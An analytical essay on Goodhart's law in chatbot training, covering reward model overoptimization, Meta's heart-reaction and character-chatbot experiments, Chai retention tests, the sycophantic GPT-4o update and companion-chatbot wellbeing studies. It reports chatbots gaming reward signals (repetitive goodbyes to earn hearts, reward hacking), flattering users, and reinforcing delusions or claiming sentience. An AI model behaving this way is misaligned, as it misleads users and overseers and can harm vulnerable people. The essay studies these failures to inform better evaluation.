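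The team loses less if it uses the score only to choose which three checkpoints to A/B test. The best of those three has an expected outcome about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, as long as the test is large enough to identify it. For the best of three checkpoints chosen at random, the figure is about 0.85.

A low validation loss can be partly luck. Suppose twenty checkpoints have true losses with a standard deviation of 0.002 nats, and a small held-out set adds independent errors of the same size. The lowest measured loss will be about 0.0053 nats below average, but that checkpoint's advantage on fresh text will be only half as large. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats overfitting in general as a case of Goodhart's law.

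*Embedded Agency* suggests that regressional Goodhart is the easiest form to overcome, because one can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much to discount a high score. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, the team would halve it. This corrects the team's forecast but doesn't change which checkpoint it chooses, because halving every score keeps the ranking the same.

All of this assumes that very large errors are rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* shows that if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme outcomes, the correlation between score and outcome can become negative among the top scorers. Accidentally training one of twenty models on the held-out text would cause an extreme error in validation loss. That model would have by far the lowest loss, and the team would pick it regardless of how good its replies were.

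### Going beyond the models already tested

Extremal Goodhart happens when a team pushes a score into a range where its old relationship with the outcome no longer holds. Suppose a company tests models with losses between 2.6 and 2.4 nats and finds that each drop of 0.1 nats adds 1% to active days. It then trains a model with a loss of 2.2 nats and expects another 2%.

Manheim and Garrabrant give two reasons why such a forecast can fail. The company may have fitted too simple a function, such as a straight line for a relationship that flattens. Or conditions may change in the new range. For example, reaching 2.2 nats might take a model so large that its replies arrive two seconds later, and in Chai's test a delay that long made conversations 6% shorter.

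A strong correlation among weak models, such as the eight versions of Meena, is therefore limited evidence about better models. Scores trained on user behavior have the same problem, which may explain why Meta's return classifier usually predicted the wrong winner in recent comparisons between models from different capability tiers.

### Lowering the loss without improving the replies

Causal Goodhart happens when a team changes the measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who raises students' grades by changing them, without teaching the students anything. A team can do the same with validation loss by adding training text that resembles the held-out set. If the held-out set consists of forum posts, training on another million forum posts will lower the loss, but users who want a role-playing partner may see no benefit. Switching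 to a tokenizer with smaller pieces can also lower the loss without benefiting users.

The link between loss and engagement can also weaken after a real improvement. Suppose good training data both lowers loss and makes replies more engaging, and differences in data explain most of the link. Once a company uses its best data for every model, those differences disappear. The remaining differences in loss may come from details such as the learning rate, whose effects users might never notice. The models have improved, but loss has become less useful for choosing between them.

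In adversarial Goodhart, someone else exploits the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a story, possibly a legend, in which British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras, so people bred them. If a chat company pays a data supplier according to how much its text lowers validation loss, the supplier has a reason to find out what is in the held-out set and sell similar text. The company can protect itself by keeping the set secret and checking the results on new text.

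A limit on how low a model's loss may go, like the one Pachocki proposed, would instead give AI developers an incentive to raise the measured loss by adding a harmless quirk, such as never writing the letter Z.

### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Han and colleagues used a classifier to predict heart ("Love") reactions to Meta AI's responses and also trained chatbots on its score. Users add a Love reaction by pressing and holding a message, and only about one message in a thousand gets one.

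Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to keep using the assistant. Users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active between days 8 and 14, compared with 5% for the same difference in thumbs-up. These results adjust for how much people used the assistant on the first day, but they compare different users. Someone who already likes the assistant may both give hearts and come back, so the results don't prove that a chatbot could keep more users by earning more hearts.

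The classifier learned from a million responses, 100,000 of which had received hearts. In later conversations, it scored a response with a heart above one without about 85% of the time. It was even better at comparing whole models. Across ten models, its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the A/B results (95% confidence interval about 0.80 to 0.99).

None of those ten models had been trained directly on the score. Han and colleagues then trained three versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. For each prompt, the model wrote four responses and learned from the one that scored highest. The versions differed only in the weight on the heart score. Separate reward models scored helpfulness and safety, which had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in every version. Users then tried the three versions in an A/B test with at least a million prompts per arm.

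| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on heart score | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in Love reactions | n/a | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 95% confidence intervals for the gains in Love reactions are about 1% to 19% and 19% to 37%. These intervals are probably too narrow, because Han and colleagues treat every prompt as independent even though one user can send many.

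The heart score still ranked the three versions correctly for Love reactions, but the quality that hearts were supposed to represent declined. The helpfulness score fell by 16% in the aggressive version, although the percentage means little because the score's zero point is arbitrary. That score also comes from a reward model trained on annotators' preferences, so it is not direct evidence of what users thought.

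The goodbyes are easier to interpret because users often give a heart to close a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one example, the chatbot answered a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. The aggressive version repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

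This looks like causal Goodhart. A satisfying conversation can lead to both a goodbye and a heart, but adding a goodbye to an unfinished conversation doesn't make it satisfying and could make it shorter. Han and colleagues don't report conversation length or retention for the three versions, so the experiment doesn't show whether more hearts meant more or less engagement.

Goodbyes accounted for only part of the gain. Responses also became more cheerful without becoming longer, and Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. With the moderate weight, Han and colleagues saw no repetitive farewells. They suggest rewarding Love reactions only when a response also scores well on helpfulness, but they had not tried this.

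They also recommend using the heart score, along with other checks, to block releases that would earn fewer hearts. The correlation of 0.95 is good evidence for using the score this way on models that weren't trained on it. For models that were, the evidence comes from just two versions, one of which had learned to exploit the score.

### Version 12 of Meta's character chatbots

Version 12 of Meta's character chatbots had a 70.7% win rate against its predecessor when a reward model scored their responses to user traffic, but its engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues report that its engagement breadth rose by only 0.05%, whereas the previous version had raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%.

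A second win rate, measured on internal traffic from Meta's staff and contractors, was a warning sign before the release, because version 12 won only 43.7% of comparisons. Nie and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had overfitted to the user traffic that the reward model was trained on. Training had pushed it toward responses that the reward model could not judge reliably, as in extremal Goodhart.

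Meta then set a 65% ceiling on the reward model's win rate, with 60% as the ideal. It also treats a large gap between the two win rates as a warning sign. The next three versions stayed within the limit, and engagement started to rise again. Version 14 had particularly strong gains of 8.8% in breadth and 11.2% in depth.

This rule is reasonable, but it rests on one failure among eight releases. Meta also changed its training data and its instructions to annotators after version 12, partly to reduce emojis, so those changes, rather than the ceiling, may have fixed the problem. Emojis don't fully explain the failure either, because version 11 also used many and was one of the most successful releases. Another company would have to find its own ceiling, since a more accurate reward model could allow a higher win rate.

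Meta's reward models also became outdated quickly. The table shows how often the models picked the response that annotators preferred, first on the last batch of comparisons in their training data and then on the next batch. Annotators read existing conversations in the static tests and chatted with a character themselves in the interactive ones.

| Last batch used in training (2024) | Static, same batch | Static, next batch | Interactive, same batch | Interactive, next batch |
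|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 60.8% | 50.3% |
| 18 October | 72.1% | 55.7% | 64.4% | 51.0% |
| 18 November | 72.5% | 61.9% | 62.8% | 54.6% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the September model was almost useless on interactive comparisons less than a month later. This may be partly because people disagree about which response is more engaging. No reward model did much better than 65% in the interactive tests, even on the batch it had trained on. But disagreement alone wouldn't explain such a large drop from one batch to the next.

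Recent data helped the chatbot as well as the reward model. Nie and colleagues trained two chatbots from the same checkpoint, the first on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the second on prompts from conversations with older versions. The first had 10.6% higher engagement depth and 1.6% higher breadth.

Correcting the reward model is not always enough, because chatbots also copy the style of the conversation so far. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from responses before the reward model scored them, so it could not reward emojis. Emoji use still rose from an average of 0.2 to 0.48 per response over 120 training steps.

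Meta's team also decided against using scores for user behavior as direct targets in reinforcement learning. People often give a thumbs-up to a final answer but not to the clarifying question that made it possible, so a chatbot trained on thumbs-up might stop asking such questions. Users also tend to react at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common, and OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025 because of its flattery. Meta instead used two of the scores, for continuing the conversation and for thumbs-up, to help select fine-tuning examples.

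### How much optimization is too much?

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured how far a chatbot can be optimized against a reward model before its quality falls. They needed far more judgments than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" judge and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices to serve as proxies. They then optimized a chatbot against a proxy, using either best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning.

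As optimization continued, the gold score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the optimized replies from the original chatbot's. For best-of-N sampling, this is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

This is the reverse of the divergence behind the added loss in the earlier table on best-of-N sampling, so the numbers differ. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gold scores closely followed

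$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and the method. The first term is the benefit of optimizing, and the second is the damage, which eventually grows faster. For best-of-N sampling, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. The table uses the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$.

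| Replies drawn | Divergence (nats) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 1.16 |

With these values, Chai's four replies are far from the peak. Best-of-N sampling with a few replies is a mild form of optimization, which fits Chai's finding that conversations were still getting longer when N reached sixteen. Reinforcement learning can change a chatbot much more.

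Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results with up to 1,000 replies, then correctly predicted the curve up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data raised the gold score and reduced its later decline, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. There was also weak evidence that two reward models with the same held-out loss are equally robust to optimization, but this loss is different from the chatbot's validation loss.

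A common safeguard is to penalize the chatbot for diverging from its original replies. In OpenAI's tests, this had the same effect as stopping training earlier and did not give a better gold score for the same amount of divergence. Meta's heart experiment also used such a penalty, but the chatbot still learned to say goodbye.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and a chatbot that optimizes for it will write far too much. Regressional Goodhart alone can't explain the fall, because with ordinary noise the gold score would keep rising, only more slowly than the proxy's. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak for adversarial Goodhart, in which a chatbot deliberately manipulates its reward model, and warned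 that the curves might not hold for more capable systems.

Later research has found the same rise and fall with newer methods. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that it can begin before a model has finished its first pass through the training data. Retraining the reward model on new feedback slows it, but each round helps less than the one before. This agrees with a rough calculation by Gao and colleagues, in which splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, adds $\beta d \ln k$ to the gold score, so going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four.

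Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimization a given amount of feedback can support. In their model, the improvement in average quality cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality between replies, $K$ is the divergence allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the fraction of all replies that suit a given prompt. If $p$ is 0.01, 10,000 comparisons can support at most 5.3 nats of useful divergence and an improvement of 3.3 standard deviations. Ten times as many comparisons raise these limits only to 7.6 nats and 3.9 standard deviations. Allowing more divergence without collecting more feedback can't raise the limit, and it gives the chatbot more room to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

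Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted relationship between data and quality with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and up to 300,000 comparisons. The relationship explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

A more accurate reward model can produce a worse model when used for training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge pairs of short stories. Some reasoned before giving a verdict, and others answered immediately. At every size tested, the reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of stories. But when the judges were used to train story-writing models, the ones that answered immediately produced better models in seven of eight comparisons.

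One writer trained by a reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803, then fell to 501 by the end of training. On the usual Elo scale, the reference judge would prefer the peak version's stories about 85% of the time. A writer trained by a reasoning judge that had no special preparation finished at 542, so improving the judge eventually made the writer worse. Stopping at the peak would have avoided this, but a company needs some other measure of quality to recognize the peak.

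The reference judge may have affected the result. Like the judges that did best, it answered without reasoning, so it might have shared their preferences. A follow-up with a different reference judge was inconclusive. The two kinds of judges also learned by different methods, so reasoning itself may not explain the difference. Like Gao and colleagues' experiments, this one used a model to represent human taste, so it is weaker evidence about real users than Meta's A/B tests.

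### Which failures can affect validation loss?

Regressional Goodhart affects any imperfect proxy, including validation loss, even if a team only chooses among finished checkpoints. Causal and adversarial Goodhart are also serious risks because a team can easily lower loss through its choice of training text. The team can usually detect this by computing loss on new text from another source. If the model's advantage disappears on that text, its lower validation loss mostly reflects a better score rather than a better model.

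Optimizing validation loss is much less likely than optimizing a reward model to produce bizarre habits such as endless goodbyes. If people in the held-out text say goodbye in 1% of their replies, a chatbot that said it in 30% would have a higher loss than one that matched them. But if a reward model gives high scores to cheerful farewells, a chatbot can keep raising its score by writing more of them.

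Lowering the loss can still reduce engagement if a chatbot is already more engaging than its held-out text. But if the training works as intended, engagement should fall only to about the level of that text. A chatbot that exploits a reward model can instead become worse than anything in the training data.

A company that wants to go beyond imitation needs a measure of how people respond to the chatbot's own replies. Training on that measure brings back the risk of overoptimization.

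An unusually large rise in loss during reinforcement learning might still be a useful warning, since it could mean that the chatbot is producing responses the reward model can't judge reliably. But Gao and colleagues caution that different training methods can need very different amounts of divergence to achieve the same improvement. A company would have to set a separate warning threshold for each method and check it against A/B tests, as Meta did with its ceiling on win rates.

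## Do long conversations, returning users and user benefit go together?

Long conversations, returning users and user benefit often don't go together. In a 30-day test at Chai, the reward model with the largest increase in conversation length had the smallest increase in retention. If measures of engagement rank models differently, validation loss can't be a good proxy for all of them. A model with higher engagement may also be worse for its users. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that users had liked in A/B tests, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people.

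### Chai's three training labels

Most of Chai's reward models learned to predict whether a user would keep chatting. Irvine and colleagues wanted to know whether a different label would improve retention in a way that conversation length didn't capture. Chai's app lets users regenerate a reply they don't like, so the team trained one reward model to predict whether the user would keep a reply rather than regenerate it, and another to predict whether the user would keep the reply and continue chatting.

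Chai assigned a separate group of new users to each of the three reward models for 30 days. A fourth group used the same chatbot without a reward model. The table shows the changes relative to that fourth group.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Regenerated replies | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% (±4.4) |
| User doesn't regenerate | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% (±4.5) |
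| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% (±4.5) |

All three improved both length and retention compared with no reward model. But predicting continuation gave the largest gain in length and the smallest in retention. The gains in retention grew steadily with the logarithm of the number of days, so a test of a few days would probably have shown much smaller differences.

Irvine and colleagues don't explain what the margins of error mean. If each group had 10,000 users (Chai's minimum for retention tests) and about 10% were still active on day 30, one standard error would be about 5 points, so the margins are probably standard errors rather than 95% confidence intervals. On the same assumptions, the 12.6-point gap between "continues" and "doesn't regenerate" is 2.8 standard errors, which would rarely occur by chance. The 5.6-point gap between "doesn't regenerate" and "both" is only 1.2 standard errors,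 so the combined label may be no better for retention.

The length figures have no margins of error. Chai's other length tests usually had margins of one to three points, so a 20-point gap is almost certainly real, though its size may not be typical. In a separate test, reward models trained on regeneration lengthened conversations by 8.6% with 1.5 million rows of data and by 20.6% with 12 million. Irvine and colleagues don't report how much data the 30-day models used.

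Average conversation length also depends on who is still chatting. Chai averaged length over the whole 30 days, so if a reward model kept casual users who would otherwise have left, their short chats would pull the average down even if nobody's conversations got shorter.

It is unclear why the regeneration label helped retention so much. Regenerations fell by about the same amount with all three reward models, so users seeing fewer replies they disliked probably doesn't explain it. Perhaps some replies, such as questions that users feel obliged to answer, keep a conversation going without making it enjoyable.

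Chai would have missed this result under its usual procedure, which was to test retention only if a reward model had lengthened conversations more than the previous best one. A reward model that lengthened them by 3.6% would not have qualified, although it improved retention twice as much as the one that lengthened them most. According to the paper's abstract, an increase in length of up to 70% also "translates to" a rise in retention of more than 30%, but in the test where retention rose by 30.3%, conversations were only 16.8% longer.

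### One score can't match two rankings

All three groups talked to the same chatbot, so its validation loss could not have told them apart.

Suppose instead that Chai had trained three separate chatbots with these results and three different losses. Loss could have ranked them correctly by length or by retention, but not by both. Whenever length and retention disagree about which of two models is better, a score that picks a winner must be wrong about one of them. If they disagree on a fraction $D$ of pairs, the score's accuracy on length, $A_L$, and on retention, $A_R$, must satisfy

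$$A_L + A_R \le 2 - D$$

Conversation length and retention rank two of the three pairs of Chai's reward models in opposite orders. A single score could therefore rank at most 67% of the pairs correctly, averaged across the two measures. Including the system without a reward model makes six pairs and raises the limit to 83%, because every reward model beat having none on both measures.

There is a similar limit on correlations. If length and retention have a correlation of $r$ across models, a score that tracks both equally well can have a correlation with each of at most

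$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{1+r}{2}}$$

| Correlation between length and retention | Highest possible correlation with both |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0.71 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 |

A team could get around this by computing loss separately on two sets of replies, such as those from conversations that ran long and those from users who came back the next day. But it would still have to decide which model to release when no model scored best on both.

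### Long sessions and frequent visits

Evidence from other chatbots comes from comparing users with each other, so it can't show what happens when a company changes the model. Brinkman and Grudin (2024), in *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor*, studied Zo, a chatbot that Microsoft ran on messaging apps from 2016 to 2019. They had the complete logs of 2,000 users and counted a session as over after a gap of more than 30 minutes. The 10% of users with the longest average sessions had fewer sessions than other users, and the 10% with the most sessions had shorter ones.

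Brinkman and Grudin ask whether designers should discourage long conversations to keep people coming back, but caution that correlational data can't answer this. Part of the pattern may be a statistical artefact. Suppose one session in ten is very long, whoever is chatting. Someone who visits once has a 10% chance of a very high average, while someone who visits ten times has almost none, because their shorter sessions bring the average down. The users with the longest average sessions will then mostly be people who came once or twice, even if long sessions don't put anyone off.

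Zo also remembered almost nothing from one message to the next. Someone who confided in it one evening might have been disappointed the next day that it had forgotten. This would be less of a problem for a chatbot with a good memory.

The types of users who had longer sessions also tended to visit more often. Brinkman and Grudin had judges read the logs and sort people by why they talked to Zo. Those who wanted a friend averaged 12.2 sessions of 22.8 exchanges, and those who treated Zo as a girlfriend averaged 10.2 sessions of 40.4 exchanges. People who mainly wanted games and other built-in skills averaged 3.3 sessions of 7.5 exchanges, although the designers had expected these features to bring people back.

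Some of this engagement was unfriendly. Trolls, who tried to trick Zo into writing something offensive, had sessions about as long as those of people seeking companionship (18.9 exchanges and 18.5). Users who did little except curse at Zo were also more engaged than average. When Zo stopped replying for a while as a penalty, they usually kept cursing.

Ratings are a more direct sign of whether people enjoyed a conversation. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (Paranjape, See and colleagues, 2020) analyzes Chirpy Cardinal, Stanford's chatbot in the Alexa Prize competition. Amazon connected Alexa users to a randomly chosen chatbot, let them talk for as long as they liked and then invited them to rate it out of five. Chirpy Cardinal's ratings rose with the number of turns in a conversation up to a point, then fell. Paranjape and colleagues suggest that the chatbot had limited material and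 that users grew dissatisfied once the novelty wore off.

They also cite a 2018 study by Venkatesh and colleagues, in which longer conversations tended to get higher ratings across all the competing chatbots. The two findings may be compatible. Half of Chirpy Cardinal's conversations lasted less than two minutes and 16 seconds, so a fall in ratings among the longest ones could leave the overall correlation positive. Both results are correlational, so they don't show that people would like a chatbot more if it kept them talking. People who already like a chatbot will probably stay longer and rate it more highly.

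A conversation can also last longer because it is going badly. Users tended to rate Chirpy Cardinal lower when they gave more commands, such as asking to change the subject, and each command adds a turn. When users insulted the chatbot and it asked why they had said that, 52% insulted it again. That rose to 64% when it also used their name. Paranjape and colleagues suspect that adding their name to the question made people defend themselves, which prolonged the argument. When the chatbot used their name but politely avoided the remark and changed the subject, 35% insulted it again.

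### The GPT-4o update

A model can do well in A/B tests and still be bad for users, as an update to GPT-4o showed. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and started to withdraw it on April 28. The updated model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

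Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the model, which covered math, coding, chat performance and personality, generally looked good. So did small A/B tests that tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and usage. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, and none of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because the users who had tried it liked it.

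*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), in the New York Times, adds that return visits were one of the measures. Four employees told the reporters that users were more likely to come back daily to this version than to the other candidates. As far as anyone knows, the test measured this correctly. OpenAI withdrew the model too quickly for anyone to learn whether those users would have kept coming back. The model's most vocal users complained as soon as everyone had it.

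OpenAI's early explanation is that several changes, each of which had looked good alone, combined to cause GPT-4o's sycophancy. One was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

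Validation loss would probably not have shown the problem. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect post-training, and loss computed on human replies after post-training could have risen whether the model had become more flattering or more helpful.

Making a model safer may also reduce engagement. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and challenged delusional thinking more. Some users found it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the head of ChatGPT told staff in October that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, in a message that linked to a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, and OpenAI faced stronger competitors by then, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

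### Do people return because a chatbot helps them?

An OpenAI spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company tracks whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to." This is reasonable, since people can easily switch to another chatbot or do something else, and they can usually tell whether a recipe worked or a story was fun. On an app for chatting with fictional characters, an enjoyable conversation is itself a benefit, even if it has no other effect on the user's life.

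Experiments also show that chatbots can help people. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews research in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. People felt better largely because they felt heard. In a six-week study, college students given a wellness chatbot improved in wellbeing relative to those without one.

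These experiments show that a chatbot can help its users on average, but they don't show that the people who return most benefit most. Brief relief from loneliness could bring someone back every evening without making them less lonely in the long run. Chatting may also replace contact with people that would help more. In a study described in the same review, texting a randomly assigned student or other peer every day reduced loneliness more than texting an AI companion, although the human pairs had first met briefly in person.

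The effects may differ greatly between people. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) concludes from earlier research that they depend on age, attachment style and how someone uses the chatbot. Isolated people may benefit from being able to talk to a chatbot at any hour, but those with little human support also seem most at risk if they come to depend on it. *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of how chatbots respond to growing attachment, cites evidence of both benefit and harm, but argues that encouraging near-total dependence is bad for the user whichever side of that debate is right.

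### Heavier users and wellbeing

Several studies have found that heavier users are worse off. The best-known is a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

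People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people, and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use, after adjusting for their scores at the start. Emotional dependence was most strongly related to time spent. But participants chose how much time to spend beyond the minimum, so someone who had a bad month might have become lonelier and turned to ChatGPT more as a result.

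The trial's randomized comparisons gave different results. People assigned the expressive voice used ChatGPT for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, 42% more than the 4.35 minutes for those assigned text. The March 2025 version of the paper reported that the voices improved some outcomes, but only after adjusting for time spent. Because the voices had changed time spent, this adjustment can bias the comparison even though people were randomly assigned. The abstract of a later version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects from any of the assigned conditions.

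The more engaging version therefore increased use without clearly helping or harming anyone. But two extra minutes a day may be too little to matter, and voice differs from text in other ways. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT was better than not using it.

A longer study is consistent with some harm. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with AI characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who had made chatting a bigger part of their daily lives were more likely to still be using the app (odds ratio 1.95). Heavy use and long-term retention went together, unlike session length and number of sessions among Zo's users.

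Sustained heavy use was also associated with slightly lower wellbeing, after adjusting for wellbeing at the start. Seeing less of other people in person accounted for most of this association. However, the follow-up survey measured chatbot use, social contact and wellbeing at the same time, so the low mood could have come first. Someone who became depressed during the year might have withdrawn from friends and chatted more. Almost two-thirds of the original participants also didn't complete the second survey, and they may have fared differently from those who did.

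### Conversations that reinforce delusions

Some of the longest conversations are clearly harmful. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots and whose logs showed signs of delusional thinking. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. A language model labeled each message for features such as flattery, romantic interest or claims that the chatbot was sentient, and its labels matched the researchers' majority verdict on 78% of a test sample.

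Moore and colleagues then estimated how many more messages followed each kind of message, adjusting for the message's position in the conversation. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also went on longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient.

These results are correlational, so they don't show that romantic messages prolonged the conversations. People who were already attached to the chatbot may have been more likely both to express romantic interest and to keep talking. Everyone in the sample had reported harm, so the study can't show how often romantic conversations are harmful, and many people may enjoy an hour of romantic role-play without being harmed.

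Users can also approve of conversations that might be bad for them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from December 2025. It looked for cases where the assistant could distort someone's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming that relatives were spying on them. These conversations received more thumbs-up ratings than usual. But ratings were lower than usual for some kinds of conversation where the harm seemed to have already happened, which suggests people sometimes change their minds once they see the consequences.

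Only 0.076% of conversations had a serious risk of distorting the user's view of reality. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of one of the three kinds of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Users returning to a coding assistant may therefore be a better sign of benefit than users returning to a companion chatbot.

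### A month with friendlier chatbots

The strongest evidence that people can want more of a chatbot without benefiting comes from a randomized trial. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, found a pattern in Llama 3.1's internal activity that made its replies more personal. Adding the pattern made the chatbot joke, express feelings and show interest in the user, while subtracting it made the chatbot cold and formal. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of the chatbot and asked them to chat with it for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

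Participants rated the friendly versions 7.4 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 9.5). But this advantage shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth, as ratings fell for the friendly versions and rose for the cold ones. Participants did not find the friendly versions more helpful; the difference was 0.2 points (−1.9 to 2.3).

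Attachment followed a different course. People with a friendly version felt 6 points sadder on average when their conversations ended, and the gap widened over the month. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in the future, although four weeks of use did not discernibly improve their mental or social health. Kirk and colleagues compare this to psychologists' distinction between liking and wanting, in which someone can keep wanting an experience that they enjoy less and less.

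Because the team assigned the versions at random, friendliness must have caused the difference in attachment. The trial is less informative about return visits, since participants had agreed to chat every weekday. The lack of a benefit isn't evidence of harm. Still, a company that tested a friendlier model for a day would have overestimated its lasting appeal by a factor of almost three.

More friendliness wasn't always better, either. The moderately friendly versions were the most engaging and produced the most attachment.

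### Measuring benefit in an A/B test

A company that wants to know whether a more engaging model is good for people has to measure that separately. It could survey a random sample of users in each arm about how lonely they felt or whether the chatbot had helped them. To detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, it would need about 6,400 answers per arm ($16/0.05^2$). It would also have to survey people who had stopped using the chatbot. Otherwise, a model could look good because the people it had harmed had left and weren't surveyed.

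An average can still hide serious harm to a few people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite an estimate by OpenAI that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a new model raised this by half, to 0.105%, an A/B test with 10,000 users per arm would include, on average, about seven such users with the old model and ten or eleven with the new one, a difference that could easily be chance. Detecting the increase reliably would take about 100,000 users per arm and an accurate way to recognize such conversations.

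The same few people could make the model look more engaging. If the average user sends ten messages a day, and one user in a thousand starts sending 300, the average rises by 2.9%. A team that judged models by total messages would see this as a success. The number of people active each day would hardly change, because each person adds only one to it, however much they write.

Since the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI has committed to blocking a release if testers' judgments or other indirect evidence point to a problem with a model's behavior, even if the A/B tests look good.
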